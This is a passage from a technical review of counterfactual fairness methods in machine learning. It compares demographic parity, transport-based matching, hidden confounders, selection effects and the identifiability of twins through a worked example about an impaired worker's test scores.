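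He accepts the other theorem for the simplest graph, in which S is a root and the noise is independent of it. He also gives a special case where both directions hold. If X = S + U_X, any linear function of X and S that satisfies demographic parity must be a multiple of X − S, which is the noise. Even with a root attribute, the converse fails in general, partly because the data may not determine which score under one value of S corresponds to which score under another.

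| Assumptions | Does counterfactual fairness imply demographic parity? | Does demographic parity imply counterfactual fairness? |
|---|---|---|
| S is a root; the noises are independent and the record determines them | Yes | Not in general |
| The same, with linear equations and a linear predictor | Yes | Yes |
| S has an observed cause | Not in general | Not in general |

The linear predictors P + U_X and P + U_X − S are counterexamples for the two entries in the last row.

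Rosenblatt and Witter also compared algorithms on the law-school data, with further tests on health care and loans. Two simple methods beat Rosenblatt and Witter's versions of the three methods from the 2017 paper on fairness, accuracy and speed. One of the two standardises the predictions within each group and then rescales them to the overall mean and spread. Silva objects to how they represented the older methods, particularly their use of fairness through unawareness in place of Level 1. Even without that objection, the result would not hold in the worker example. Standardising the test scores within each level of severity gives about 1.1 times X − S, so the worker would get 2.2 and the twin 6.6.

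The claim of equivalence has had some influence. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) cites the two theorems as established and concludes that counterfactual fairness fails the same requirements as demographic parity, including detecting discrimination through proxies. That conclusion depends on the second theorem, so it has the same error.

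### Matching one group to another

Specifying a full causal model is difficult, so some researchers build counterfactuals by matching people in one group with people in another. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues, 2021) does this with optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another while moving people's features as little as possible, usually measured by the average squared distance. With a single feature, the optimal match preserves rank, so someone at the 90th percentile of one group is matched to the 90th percentile of the other.

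When applied to the heights and weights of 247 men and 260 women, the method gave a man of 190 cm and 80 kg a female counterpart of 177 cm and 59 kg. On the law-school data, transport and a linear causal model gave fairly similar counterparts. The linear model, which adds a fixed amount to each student's scores, produced some grade-point averages above the maximum of 4.0. Transport stays closer to the data because it matches the observed distribution of the other group.

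The observed distribution of the other group is the right target when no other feature in the model is a causal parent of S and the noise of S is independent of the noise behind the other features. De Lara and colleagues call this condition relative exogeneity. It implies ignorability, so the twins of one group, taken as a population, have the distribution that the other group has in the data. A causal model is still necessary to determine which twin belongs to which person.

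Optimal transport finds the correct twins under three further conditions: the record determines the noise, the features are continuous with finite variances, and the map from people to twins is the gradient of a convex function. Such gradients generalise increasing functions to several dimensions. Linear models with additive noise qualify, because each twin differs from the person by a constant shift. A model with X₁ = U₁ and X₂ = S·X₁² + U₂ does not qualify, even though S is a root in it.

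De Lara and colleagues describe relative exogeneity as "almost systematically verified in fairness problems", with gender, race and age in mind. The assumption does not hold for the worker. Scores are Gaussian with variance 9 at both levels of severity, and their mean is 2 at S = 2 and 0 at S = 0. Matching by rank therefore subtracts 2 from every score, which implies that removing the impairment would lower the worker's score from 4 to 2. Removing it would actually raise the score to 6, which is the true twin's score.

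Including work history in the match doesn't help. The best joint match subtracts 2 from both P and X, which maps the worker at (2, 4) to a person with less experience at (0, 2). The true twins of people with severity 2 have an average score of 4, but people who actually have severity 0 average 0, so the method matches to the wrong population.

An auditor who relied on these matches would wrongly pass X − S, which gives the worker and the matched person 2 each, and wrongly fail P + U_X, which gives them 4 and 2.

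Matching can also be abused. De Lara and colleagues prove that any classifier that satisfies demographic parity is counterfactually fair under some matching of the groups. This closely resembles Rosenblatt and Witter's second theorem, but De Lara and colleagues present it as a danger, because a company could choose the matching that makes its classifier count as fair. They ask practitioners to justify the matching they use.

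### Matching within equal work histories

The employer gets the right twin by matching only people with the same work history. Among people with P = 2, scores at each severity have variance 1, with a mean of 2 at S = 2 and 4 at S = 0. The worker's score of 4 is two standard deviations above the mean for their severity, and a score of 6 has the same rank at S = 0. Matching this way works because ignorability holds among people with equal P. Their scores at any given severity differ only through U_X, which is independent of S.

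Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic (2025), in *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness*, combine transport with a causal graph. Their algorithm changes a person's features one at a time, in causal order. For the first feature, it finds the person's rank within their own group and assigns the value at that rank in the other group. For each later feature, it ranks the person among members of their own group with similar values of that feature's causal parents. It then assigns the value at the same rank among members of the other group whose parent values are similar to the person's counterfactual ones.

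The causal graph can affect the result. In one artificial example, a model gives a person with two features a score of 18.2 per cent. The counterfactual score is 61.4 per cent if the first feature causes the second and 56.3 per cent if the second causes the first. The graph mattered little on the law-school data. Replacing each Black student with a white counterpart raised the predicted chance of an above-median first-year grade, on average. For a model that used race, the average rise was 0.372 with sequential transport and 0.373 with ordinary optimal transport. Without race as an input, it was 0.18 with either method.

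The algorithm treats S as a variable with no parents, so in the worker's case it would make the same error as ordinary transport. It would start with P and, because people with severity 0 have less exposure, change the worker's P from 2 to 0, which would lower the score from 4 to 2. A small change would fix this error. The algorithm would transport only the features that descend from S and leave all others at their recorded values.

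The method in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) recovers only a student's ability and redraws the other disturbances. It replaces overall parity with parity among people who share the same value of V, the recovered part of the noise. The paper proves this condition equivalent to counterfactual fairness with redrawn disturbances. If V contains all the noise except that of S, each group has only one possible prediction at each value of V, so the condition reduces to equal predictions for a person and their twin.

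An artificial data set from the same paper shows how overall parity can go wrong even when S is a root. Ability V is uniform between 0 and 1 in both groups. The feature X equals V plus noise in one group and −V plus noise in the other. A person in the first group with V = 0.9 and no noise has X = 0.9, and their twin has X = −0.9. Matching the two groups by rank subtracts 1 from X, so it pairs this person with someone at −0.1, the typical value for an ability of 0.1. Rank matching therefore pairs the most able people in one group with the least able in the other.

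The difference also appeared in the law-school data. A method that enforced overall parity between Black and white students was about as accurate as the new method, but it left 8.8 per cent of the original counterfactual unfairness, compared with 0.9 per cent for the new method. When an autoencoder estimated ability, enforcing overall parity raised the measured unfairness to nearly 17 times that of the unconstrained model. In that experiment, a predictor that used only the estimated ability still had 69 per cent of the original gap between the races, so the estimate must have depended on race. The autoencoder may have failed to separate ability from race, or the assumption of independence may have been wrong, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

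The paper assumes that V is independent of S. If we take V = P for the worker, that assumption fails, but the equivalence still holds because the remaining noise, U_X, is independent of both P and S. However, the formula for the most accurate fair predictor no longer holds. It weights each severity by its frequency in the whole population, which gives 2P + U_X. Weighting each severity by its frequency among people with the same work history gives 1.5P + U_X, which is more accurate.

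Parity at each value of V needs more data than overall parity. The method divides V into intervals and compares the groups within each one. The intervals must be narrow enough that people in them have similar ability, but wide enough to contain enough people to compare. With n records, the guaranteed upper bound on unfairness shrinks roughly as n^(−1/3), so halving it takes about eight times as many records. The paper proves that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method can estimate the best fair predictor at a faster rate under the same assumptions.

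### When a group criterion is enough

Nobody observes twins, so a group criterion that could replace counterfactual fairness would help auditors. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that in its model of graduate admissions, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity if sex shares no hidden causes with the other variables. Under that condition, a test that rejects parity also rejects counterfactual fairness. In the worker's case, the same test would reject P + U_X even though it is counterfactually fair.

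Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, work out which group criterion corresponds to counterfactual fairness in different causal settings. They give three examples:

- Race affects whether the police record a crime but not whether a person commits one. Counterfactual fairness then coincides with demographic parity.
- A hospital has laboratory results only for people who took a test, and both illness and social status make testing more likely. The matching criterion is equalised odds, which requires the same distribution of predictions in every group among people with the same outcome.
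- A bank has records only for its own customers, who chose it partly because of their finances and partly because of the sensitive attribute. The matching criterion is calibration, which requires people with the same prediction to have the same chance of the outcome in every group.

These results were checked on census income data with an invented attribute. In each setting, a counterfactually fair predictor violated the matching criterion by at most 0.004 and the other two criteria by between 0.08 and 0.82.

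The equivalences depend on strong assumptions. S must have no causes in common with the other variables. Once S is known, only features that S does not affect may carry information about the outcome. The graph must also be faithful, meaning that no causal effects cancel exactly. Faithfulness rules out predictors such as X − S, where subtracting S cancels its effect on X. But training a model to satisfy parity often produces that kind of cancellation, as Silva points out for the linear case. Anthis and Veitch's suggestion to enforce counterfactual fairness with group fairness tools is risky for the same reason. The equivalences are safer for checking a predictor that uses only features unaffected by S.

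Jung and colleagues describe how the link breaks for photographs. If another attribute of the image is correlated with the sensitive one but not caused by it, training a classifier for counterfactual fairness can move it further from equalised odds. They suggest restoring the link by making the classifier insensitive to the other attribute. In the worker example, this would mean ignoring work history, which would make the predictions much less accurate.

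An easier option for the employer's auditor is to compare predictions only among people with equal work histories. Anthis and Veitch show that this kind of conditional parity can correspond to counterfactual fairness when holding some factors constant blocks every path between S and the features S does not affect. Among people with P = 2, the predictor P + U_X averages 2 at every severity, so it passes. X − S fails because it averages 0 when severity is 2 but 4 when severity is 0.

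Some unfair predictors would still pass. For example, a predictor could add U_X to P for people with above-average impairment and subtract it for everyone else. Among people with equal P, the predictions would have the same distribution at every severity, because U_X is symmetric around zero. The worker would get 4, and the twin with average impairment would get 0.

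## Hidden common causes and selected samples

An auditor can compare workers with equal work histories only if someone has recorded those histories. Suppose now that the employer's file contains only S and X, while the equations that generate them stay the same.

### A wrong model that fits perfectly

Severity has variance 2, the score has variance 11, and their covariance is 2. An analyst who assumes that S is a root attribute and that the noises are independent will therefore fit

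X = S + e

where e is Gaussian with variance 9. This model reproduces the joint distribution of S and X exactly, so no amount of data on these two variables can count against it. Yet it implies that each unit of impairment raises the score by 1, when it really lowers it by 1.

The worker with S = 2 and X = 4 has e = 2. According to the model, the twin with no impairment scores 2 and also has e = 2, so any predictor built on e passes an audit that uses the same model. But the true twin scores 6 and has e = 6. Here e is the same residual, X − S, that an avoidable mistake produced earlier, but now the employer lacks the variable needed to correct it.

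With P hidden, the correct model is X = −S + V, where V = 2P + U_X. V has a correlation of 0.69 with S because hazardous work affects both. Other models fit equally well. For any slope b, the equation X = bS + noise matches the data if the noise has the right correlation with S:

| Effect of S on X | Correlation of the noise with S | Worker's score if S were 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.43 | 4 |
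| −1 (true) | 0.69 | 6 |
| −2 | 0.82 | 8 |

V is still a counterfactually fair predictor, and it equals X + S, so the employer could be fair without knowing anyone's work history. But to compute V this way, the employer must know that the effect of S on X is −1, which the data on S and X do not determine.

### How selection links S to the noise

Fawkes and colleagues show that the same problem can arise when S is a root, because of the way people enter a data set. They use the example of sex at birth, which is close to random, so they treat the general population as a large randomised trial in which the noises are independent and ignorability holds.

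A law-school data set contains only people who finished college, took the entrance exam and applied. Ignorability among these people would mean that the male applicants, had they been born female, would all still have done these things and would have earned the same grades as the women who applied. Fawkes and colleagues give the example of the 1950s, when most men at college would probably not have gone had they been born female.

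The employer's test shows how selection creates the link. Suppose the impairment dates from birth, so that S is independent of 2P + U_X in the whole population, and the employer keeps records only of people who scored at least 3. Someone with an impairment of 2 needs 2P + U_X to be at least 5 to be on file, while someone with no impairment needs only 3. Among the people on file, 2P + U_X averages 7.0 for the first group and 5.4 for the second, so a severe impairment is evidence of other strengths. The average scores on file are 5.0 and 5.4, so an impairment of 2 seems to lower the score by 0.4 points, when it actually lowers it by 2.

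Let D be 1 for people in the data set and 0 for everyone else. Proposition 2 of Fawkes and colleagues gives the general condition for independent-noise models in which S shares no causes with other variables. One of these models has the correct counterfactuals for the data set if and only if W(s), the features people would have under each value of S, is independent of S among people with D = 1.

The earlier result that such models imply ignorability proves one direction. The proof of the other direction constructs a model in which a person's noise is the full list of features they would have under each value of S, and the equation selects the entry for their actual value. If that list is independent of S in the data set, this model has independent noise and the right twins.

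Proposition 3 turns the condition into one about who gets selected. Let D(s′) be 1 if the person would have entered the data set with S set to s′. For every combination of s, s′ and features w that occurs,

Pr( D(s) = 1 | W = w, S = s ) / Pr( D = 1 | S = s ) = Pr( D(s′) = 1 | W = w, S = s ) / Pr( D = 1 | S = s′ )

In words, a person's chance of selection divided by the average for their group must equal their twin's chance divided by the average for the twin's group. The employer's file fails this test. The worker with a score of 4 and the twin with a score of 6 are both certain to be on file, but only 11 per cent of people with an impairment of 2 are included, compared with 23 per cent of people with none. The ratios are therefore 8.9 for the worker and 4.3 for the twin.

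A researcher can defend an independent-noise model by arguing that there was no selection, as in a census, or that selection was random. Otherwise the effects of S and the features on selection would have to balance exactly as Proposition 3 requires. Fawkes and colleagues see no reason to expect that balance among law-school applicants.

If it fails, a predictor may still satisfy demographic parity. By Proposition 6, any predictor that is counterfactually fair according to one of these models has the same distribution in every group within the data set. This holds even if the model's counterfactuals are wrong, as with predictors built on e. Parity is not guaranteed for people outside the data set, so an employer who trained a predictor on past hires and then scored all applicants could lose parity as well.

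Fawkes and colleagues reject two interpretations of the model's twins. The first is that the twins describe people who would have entered the data set with either value of S. Nobody can identify those people, just as nobody can tell from a medical trial with deaths in both arms which patients would have survived under either treatment. The second is that the twins describe a change of sex at the moment of application. The applicant's grades came earlier, so they should stay as they are, but the fitted model changes them.

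### Women in three data sets

Proposition 3 leads to a test that needs only the proportion of women in a data set and in the population. The twin's chance of selection cannot exceed 1. A woman's chance therefore cannot exceed the selection rate of women divided by that of men. If it does for any combination of features, no independent-noise model of the kind described above has the correct counterfactuals. Fawkes and colleagues calculated the limit for three standard data sets, using World Bank estimates for the population:

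| Data set | Women in data set | Women in population | Limit on a woman's chance of selection | Violation shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 33% | 50.9% | 0.475 | Yes |
| Law School | 43.8% | 49.7% | 0.753 | No |
| German Credit | 31% | 51.5% | 0.421 | No |

The appendix to their paper gives 0.789 for Law School, which is the value that the listed percentages imply.

They show a violation only for the Adult dataset, whose compilers took records from the 1994 US census database and applied fixed rules, such as positive working hours and earnings above $100. A woman in the database who met the rules was certain to be included. For Proposition 3 to hold, her male twin would have needed a 210 per cent chance of inclusion, which is impossible. The same contradiction arises whenever a fixed rule guarantees some people a place and their group has the lower overall selection rate. The argument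 treats the census database as the whole population, which does not affect the result if women's share of the database matched their share of the country.

No such rule guaranteed anyone a place in the other two data sets. A violation in the law-school data would require a set of grades and test scores at which more than three quarters of women entered the data, and Fawkes and colleagues do not show that one exists. They also warn that finding no clear violation is not evidence that an independent-noise model is right.

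The result for Adult also affects Chiappa and Gillam's path-specific analysis of that data set, because the usual proof that data can determine path-specific effects assumes independent noise.

### The exceptional disabled applicant

In another example from Fawkes and colleagues, S is a disability that halves the time a person can spend studying. Someone who has it and still earns the grades to apply to law school is probably exceptional, and would have done far better without it. But if a model assumes ignorability among applicants, removing the disability makes disabled applicants, as a group, resemble the others. The twin of a typical disabled applicant is then an average applicant without the disability, so a predictor that is fair according to this model gives no credit for earning the same grades with half the study time.

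Silva replies that counterfactual fairness does recognise such people. Suppose two candidates have the same score x and only the first has the disability, which never raises anyone's score. The first would have scored at least x without the disability, and the second would have scored at most x with it. The first candidate's potential scores with and without the disability are therefore at least as high as the second's, so any prediction that increases with both scores is also at least as high for the first candidate.

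The inequality is correct, but it allows a tie. If the fitted effect of the disability on scores is zero, both candidates get the same prediction and the exceptional one gets no credit. In the employer's selected file, the fitted effect has the right sign but is too small. In the earlier example, two people both scored 4 with impairments of 2 and 0, and their true potential scores averaged 5 and 3. A straight line through the average scores on file, 5.0 and 5.4, gives them 4.2 and 3.8, so the first person's advantage shrinks from 2 points to 0.4.

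Silva's argument thus shows that the definition of counterfactual fairness is not at fault, given a causal model with the right potential scores. The objection still holds for models fitted to selected samples. Silva agrees that selection matters and adds that it often changes between training and use. His assumption that the disability never raises a score is still useful, because an employer who accepted it would have to reject X = S + e.

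### Trying a range of correlations

An analyst who doesn't know how strongly the noise is correlated with S can try a range of values and see how much the conclusions change. If only S and X are recorded, allowing a correlation of up to 0.5 in either direction puts the unimpaired twin's score between −0.4 and 4.4, which excludes the true value of 6. Raising the limit to 0.7 widens the range to between −2.2 and 6.2, which includes the true value. Adding the assumption that impairment never raises a score narrows this to between 4 and 6.2. The employer would then know that the predictor e is unfair by at least 2 points, though nothing in the data supports 0.7 over 0.5.

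Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, developed this kind of analysis for models with additive noise. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Fit a model with independent noises and train a predictor on its residuals.
2. Fit a second model to the same data, with the noises of two features correlated at a chosen level p.
3. Use the second model to generate everyone's twin, and calculate the twin's residuals under the first model.
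4. Average the squared difference between the predictions for person and twin, and repeat for other values of p.

On the law-school data, where p is the correlation between the noise terms of GPA and LSAT, unfairness rose as soon as p moved away from zero, grew only gradually between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. The researchers suspect that a slight misfit of the model caused the first rise and numerical instability caused the last. Results were similar on data from a 2014 survey of British health-service staff. The task there was to predict health from three measures of job satisfaction, with race as the sensitive attribute and three correlations to vary.

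In both data sets, the predictor's unfairness stayed below that of ordinary predictors that used all the features, with or without race. But the comparison uses two different measures. Kilbertus and colleagues calculated how far the ordinary predictors' outputs on real records were from the fair predictor's, rather than how far they differed between a person and their twin.

A hidden cause of two features is less of a threat to counterfactual fairness than a hidden cause of S and a feature. Suppose race is a root that affects both GPA and LSAT, and all the equations are linear. If a hidden cause makes the GPA and LSAT noises correlated, we can write the LSAT noise as κ times the GPA noise plus an independent remainder r. A regression of LSAT on race and GPA then has the wrong coefficients, but its residual is r. Since r is a combination of noises that race does not affect, it is the same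 for a student and their counterfactual twin, so a predictor that uses it is still fair. The unfairness measured on the law-school data therefore probably comes from another part of the fitting, such as the penalty on large coefficients.

The worker's case involves the dangerous kind of hidden cause. Both experiments assume that S has no link to the noise of any feature. With P hidden, there is only one feature, so the procedure would have no correlation to vary. Kilbertus and colleagues say that S need not be exogenous and that they assume it is only to simplify the presentation.

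Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, allow S to share hidden causes with the outcome and the other variables. The user chooses a number Γ that limits how much the hidden causes may differ between people who naturally have a given value of S and people who were assigned it. With Γ = 1 there is no difference. For any larger Γ, formulas give the highest and lowest possible direct, indirect and spurious effects of S. They then train a neural network to predict the outcome while keeping the worst-case effects within set limits.

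In a synthetic test with strong hidden confounding, the bounds on the direct effect were 0.06 to 0.14 for an ordinary predictor, 0.05 to 0.06 for one trained to be fair on the assumption of no hidden causes, and 0.00 to 0.01 for the new method. On real data about American drug offenders, an ordinary model predicted much longer prison sentences for non-white offenders than for white ones, while the new method predicted similar sentences for both. Nobody knows the true causal effects in the prison data, so the similar predictions do not show that the new method was fair.

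The bounds contain the true effects only if Γ is large enough, and its value must come from expert judgement or a rule of thumb. The method also controls average effects within groups, and these can be zero even if individual workers and their twins get different predictions. To give full credit for experience, the employer would have to set a loose limit on spurious effects. *The Fragility of Fairness*, a 2024 paper, applies sensitivity analysis to further problems, including selection and proxy labels, where a recorded outcome such as arrest stands in for the one of interest.

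### Recording the background variables

The standard fairness model of Plečko and Bareinboim does not assume that S is a root. It sorts the variables into four groups: the sensitive attribute S, background variables that S does not affect but may share causes with, intermediate variables that S may affect, and the outcome. In the COMPAS data, for example, age and sex are background variables for race, while juvenile offences, earlier adult offences and the degree of the charge are intermediate. The analyst does not need to know what causes what within a group.

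*Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* explains that adjusting for the background variables blocks every non-causal route between the attribute and the outcome. The employer can do this by recording P and including it in the regression, as before. The adjustment works whether hazardous work causes impairment or both result from, say, the region where someone grew up, provided that the region has no other influence on scores.

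This approach assumes that the groups share no other hidden causes. If P is missing, the background group is empty and the model is again X = S + e. The COMPAS diagram omits neighbourhood, which may well be linked to race and, through heavier policing, to the number of recorded offences. Plečko and Bareinboim discuss ways to relax the assumption, but many applications keep it. For instance, *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination* (2025) assumes no hidden confounders and acknowledges that they could distort its measure of direct discrimination.

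### Testing admissions at Berkeley

Data can sometimes refute a claim of fairness even when some causes are hidden. The original 1975 analysis of graduate admissions at Berkeley compared men and women within departments and found no pattern of discrimination. The statistician William Kruskal objected that an unrecorded factor, such as an applicant's state of residence, might affect both the choice of department and the admission decision. Comparing applicants within departments could then give the wrong answer.

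*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* allows for such a factor but assumes that it is unrelated to sex. Suppose that sex has no direct effect on decisions. Whether a given department would admit an applicant then depends only on their other characteristics. Hidden characteristics have the same distribution among men and women, so the department would admit the same share of each sex if everyone applied to it. The men who apply there and get in are part of the share it would admit, and the women who apply there and are rejected are part of the share it would reject. So the first group as a share of all men, plus the second as a share of all women, cannot exceed 1. The same holds with the sexes exchanged. A violation would prove that sex affects decisions directly.

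The researchers applied this test to the six largest departments. They drew a million samples from the range of probabilities consistent with the data and found no violation. They conclude that fairness is "undecidable" from these data, because models with and without discrimination can satisfy the inequalities.

These data could not have failed the test. In the six-department counts, less than a third of the men and less than a third of the women applied to any one department, so the two shares could never add up to more than two thirds. The inequalities would have held even if every department had admitted all the men and rejected all the women. The test has more power when most applicants apply to one department or job.

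It would not help the employer, because it assumes that nothing hidden affects both S and the outcome. The paper leaves selection to future work, but notes that allowing for selection would only add to the models that fit, so the verdict for Berkeley would stay the same.

### Instruments for the sensitive attribute

An instrument is a variable that affects S, affects the outcome only through S, and shares no causes with the outcome. Suppose the employer's file includes an inherited spinal weakness, Z, which worsens impairment but is unrelated to work history and has no other effect on test scores. Let Z account for half the variance of U_S. Its covariance is then 0.5 with S and −0.5 with X, and dividing the second by the first gives −1, the true effect of impairment. The employer can then calculate X + S and treat the worker and the twin alike without recording P.

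This division works only for linear equations. According to *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination*, methods based on instruments estimate only population averages, so they cannot provide the twins of particular people. Braun, Peña and Daoud (2025) prove in *Flow IV* that such methods can provide these twins under stronger assumptions. In the employer example, the score must increase strictly with its own noise at every severity, and every severity must be possible at every value of the instrument. Any model that meets these conditions, respects the causal graph and reproduces the joint distribution of Z, S and X gives the correct twins, even if the noises of S and X are correlated.

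Braun and colleagues learn such a model with normalizing flows, the invertible networks that Javaloy and colleagues used for models with independent noise. They add another flow to generate correlated noises. In three synthetic tests, the method predicted counterfactual outcomes about as well as, or better than, two earlier instrument-based methods at almost every level of confounding. Its advantage was largest when the noise did not simply add to the outcome.

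They also reanalysed a study of Chinese aid to African regions, using Chinese steel production as the instrument and night-time light as a measure of economic development. The original study had found a small positive effect of aid. The flow's estimate was compatible with no effect, and its confidence interval included most of the original estimates.

None of these experiments concerns fairness, and suitable instruments for sensitive attributes are rare. A weak spine is a plausible instrument for back injuries, but it is hard to think of anything that changes a person's race and affects their test scores only through race. The theorem also assumes continuous variables, which excludes most records of sex, race and religion.

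An instrument does not solve selection either. If the file contains only people who scored at least 3, those with a weak spine needed other strengths to get in. Z is therefore correlated with 2P + U_X among the people on file, so it is no longer a valid instrument. The employer would need the scores of the people who failed.

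## When data determine the inverse map

Hidden causes and selection can prevent the employer from recovering the noise, but the inverse map may be unknown even when the causal graph is right, the noises are independent and the employer has unlimited data. For example, let S be 0 or 1, and let U be a noise term that is independent of S and symmetric around zero. In one model, X = U in both groups. In another, X = U when S = 0 and X = −U when S = 1.

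Because U and −U have the same distribution, the two models produce identical data. Even an experiment that assigned S at random would not distinguish them. Yet a person with S = 0 and X = 1.5 has a counterfactual twin with X = 1.5 in the first model and X = −1.5 in the second. The predictor Ŷ = X is therefore counterfactually fair in the first model but not in the second.

Both models have an exact inverse, so invertibility does not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues assume that the map is invertible for each value of S, which guarantees that each person has a single twin but doesn't determine who the twin is. Their bound on unfairness doesn't help either, because it grows with the largest error in the estimated twins. The error is 3 for this person and has no upper limit if U is Gaussian.

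The problem can also arise when the noise is not symmetric around zero. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs* (Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman, 2023) gives an example with noise U that is uniform between 0 and 1. The outcome is U in one group, and in the other it is U − 1 under one possible equation and −U under another. For someone in the second group with an outcome of −0.2, the counterfactual outcome in the first group is 0.8 under the first equation and 0.2 under the second. The example is meant to warn researchers who fit a neural network to each variable given its causes and then use the network to compute counterfactuals.

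### Scores that nobody observes together

Silva gives a Gaussian version with a range of possible twins. Each person has two potential scores, X(0) and X(1), one for each value of S, with correlation ρ across people. If S is independent of both, the data determine the mean and variance of each score but not ρ, because nobody's record contains both scores. If both have mean 0 and variance 1, someone with X(0) = x has a twin whose score is Gaussian with mean ρx and variance 1 − ρ². The two-equation case corresponds to ρ = 1 and ρ = −1.

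The same doubt affects the worker. The equation X = 2P − S + U_X uses one value of U_X at every severity. Suppose instead that each severity has its own noise term with variance 1, and that the terms for S = 2 and S = 0 have a correlation of ρ. The worker's noise at S = 2 is 2, so the twin's score at S = 0 averages 4 + 2ρ:

| Correlation ρ | Twin's average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
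| 1 (the running example) | 6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 4 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | 0 |

The average effect of impairment is −1 point per unit in every row, so an experiment could find this average but not the worker's twin. An employer who made no assumption about ρ could use only P, which would raise the error in predicting the later rating from 2 to 3. If ρ lies strictly between −1 and 1, the twin could have any score, so a predictor that used the score could not predict the same rating for every possible twin.

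Silva similarly points out that equations such as X = S + ε are stronger assumptions than they look, because a single number, ε, fixes a person's score at every level of S. Replacing ε with a separate noise term for each level changes the counterfactual twins, but no experiment could detect the change.

### Three variables and Proposition 4

The 2024 paper by Ehyaei and colleagues adapts an example in which two models agree on the results of every possible experiment. V₁, the sensitive attribute, is 0 or 1 with equal probability, as is U₂, and V₂ = V₁(1 − U₂). The third noise term, U₃, is uniform from 0 to N. It must take whole-number values, since otherwise the record below would have probability zero. The equation for V₃ has two cases:

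- If V₁ and V₂ differ, V₃ equals V₂ when U₃ = 0 and V₁ when U₃ is above 0.
- If V₁ and V₂ are equal, V₃ is U₃ in model A and N − U₃ in model B.

A person with the record (1, 0, 0) must have U₃ = 0, because V₁ and V₂ differ and V₃ equals V₂. Setting V₁ to 0 leaves V₂ at 0, so the two are now equal. The person's counterfactual twin is then (0, 0, 0) in model A and (0, 0, N) in model B, where N can be as large as we like. The models agree on all data and experiments because U₃ and N − U₃ have the same distribution.

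The paper concludes from this example that if S has any descendants, estimating a causal fair metric (a distance that is zero between twins) requires the true structural equations, whatever the amount or type of data (Proposition 4). The example proves only that data and a graph are not always enough. The results below show that adding an assumption about the form of the equations can be enough, even if the equations themselves are unknown.

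Ehyaei and colleagues respond by learning the distance from labelled pairs of people. In a test based on the Adult census data, the learned distance correctly classified 95 per cent of pairs as similar or dissimilar when trained on exact distances. Accuracy fell to 82 per cent when the training labels were only "similar" or "dissimilar", and to 62 per cent when they showed only which of two people was closer to a third. The researchers generated these labels from an assumed causal model. An employer without such a model would need someone who could recognise twins to supply the labels.

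### What monotone equations recover

In a triangular monotone map, each output depends only on its own noise term and those earlier in the causal order, and strictly increases with its own. The worker's map meets these conditions because S = 0.5u_P + u_S increases with u_S, and X = 1.5u_P − u_S + u_X increases with u_X.

If two such maps use the same causal order, each have mutually independent noises, and produce the same distribution of data, then each noise term in one is an invertible function of the corresponding term in the other. Javaloy and colleagues take this theorem from *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* by Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022) and apply it to causal models without loops in which the equations and their inverses are differentiable. A fitted model that meets these conditions and matches the data distribution therefore recovers each noise term up to an invertible function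 of that term.

Xi and Bloem-Reddy derive the result from the general principle that any change of noise that leaves the data the same must turn one permitted map into another and one permitted noise distribution into another. Inverting or composing triangular monotone maps gives another triangular monotone map, so the change of noise must be one too. For a fixed order, only one triangular monotone map carries a given distribution to another, provided both have positive density everywhere. If both distributions consist of independent terms, matching each term's quantiles separately gives such a map, so it is the only one.

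For example, a network that assumes standard Gaussian noise would return (1, 1, 2) for the worker, whose true noise values are (2, 1, 2). The first value is halved because U_P has a standard deviation of 2. Fixing every noise distribution in advance removes the freedom to relabel the noise.

The theorem requires the right causal order. *Learning Causal Graphs via Monotone Triangular Transport Maps* (2023) proves that, with monotone equations, every order compatible with the causal graph gives the same equations. An incompatible order can fit the data just as well and still give the wrong twin. If the employer's software puts S before P, it fits P = S + noise and X = 2P − S + U_X. The worker's noise for P is then 0, so setting S to 0 also lowers P to 0, and the twin scores 2 instead of 6.

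### Why the relabelling does no harm

Let f be the true equation for a variable, u its noise and h the relabelling. The fitted model recovers h(u) and has the equation f̂(parents, û) = f(parents, h⁻¹(û)). For the twin, it computes

f̂(new parents, h(u)) = f(new parents, h⁻¹(h(u))) = f(new parents, u)

which is the true value. The network that returns 1 for the worker's U_P doubles it again when it generates P. A predictor built from the relabelled noise is also still fair, because h(u) is the same for a person and their twin whenever u is.

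This argument works only if h is the same function for all values of the parents. In the two-equation case, the relabelling is u when S = 0 and −u when S = 1, so moving from one group to the other reverses the sign. *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah, 2023) proves the general rule for bijective equations, in which noise values and outcomes correspond one to one for each value of the parents. Two such equations give the same twins if and only if they are connected by a relabelling that is the same for all parent values.

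Bijective equations include additive noise models and two extensions of them. A location-scale model also multiplies the noise by a positive function of the parents, so an impairment could both lower scores and widen their spread. A post-nonlinear model applies an invertible function to the output of an additive noise model. All three are monotone in the noise, in a direction that doesn't depend on the parents.

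For a single feature with independent noise, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues state that strict monotonicity is enough to identify the twins. The direction must be the same for all parent values, or the two-equation case would be a counterexample. The reason is that if a score increases with its noise, a person's rank in the noise equals their rank in the score among people with the same parent values. Since the noise has the same distribution at all parent values, this rank carries over to the twin:

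x′ = F⁻¹( F(x | parents) | new parents )

Here F(x | parents) is the share of people with those parent values who score at most x, and F⁻¹ turns a share back into a score. *Triangular Flows for Generative Modeling* (2021) gives the same quantile-matching rule for triangular monotone maps in one dimension. This rule also matched the worker's score of 4 to the twin's 6 among people with equal work histories.

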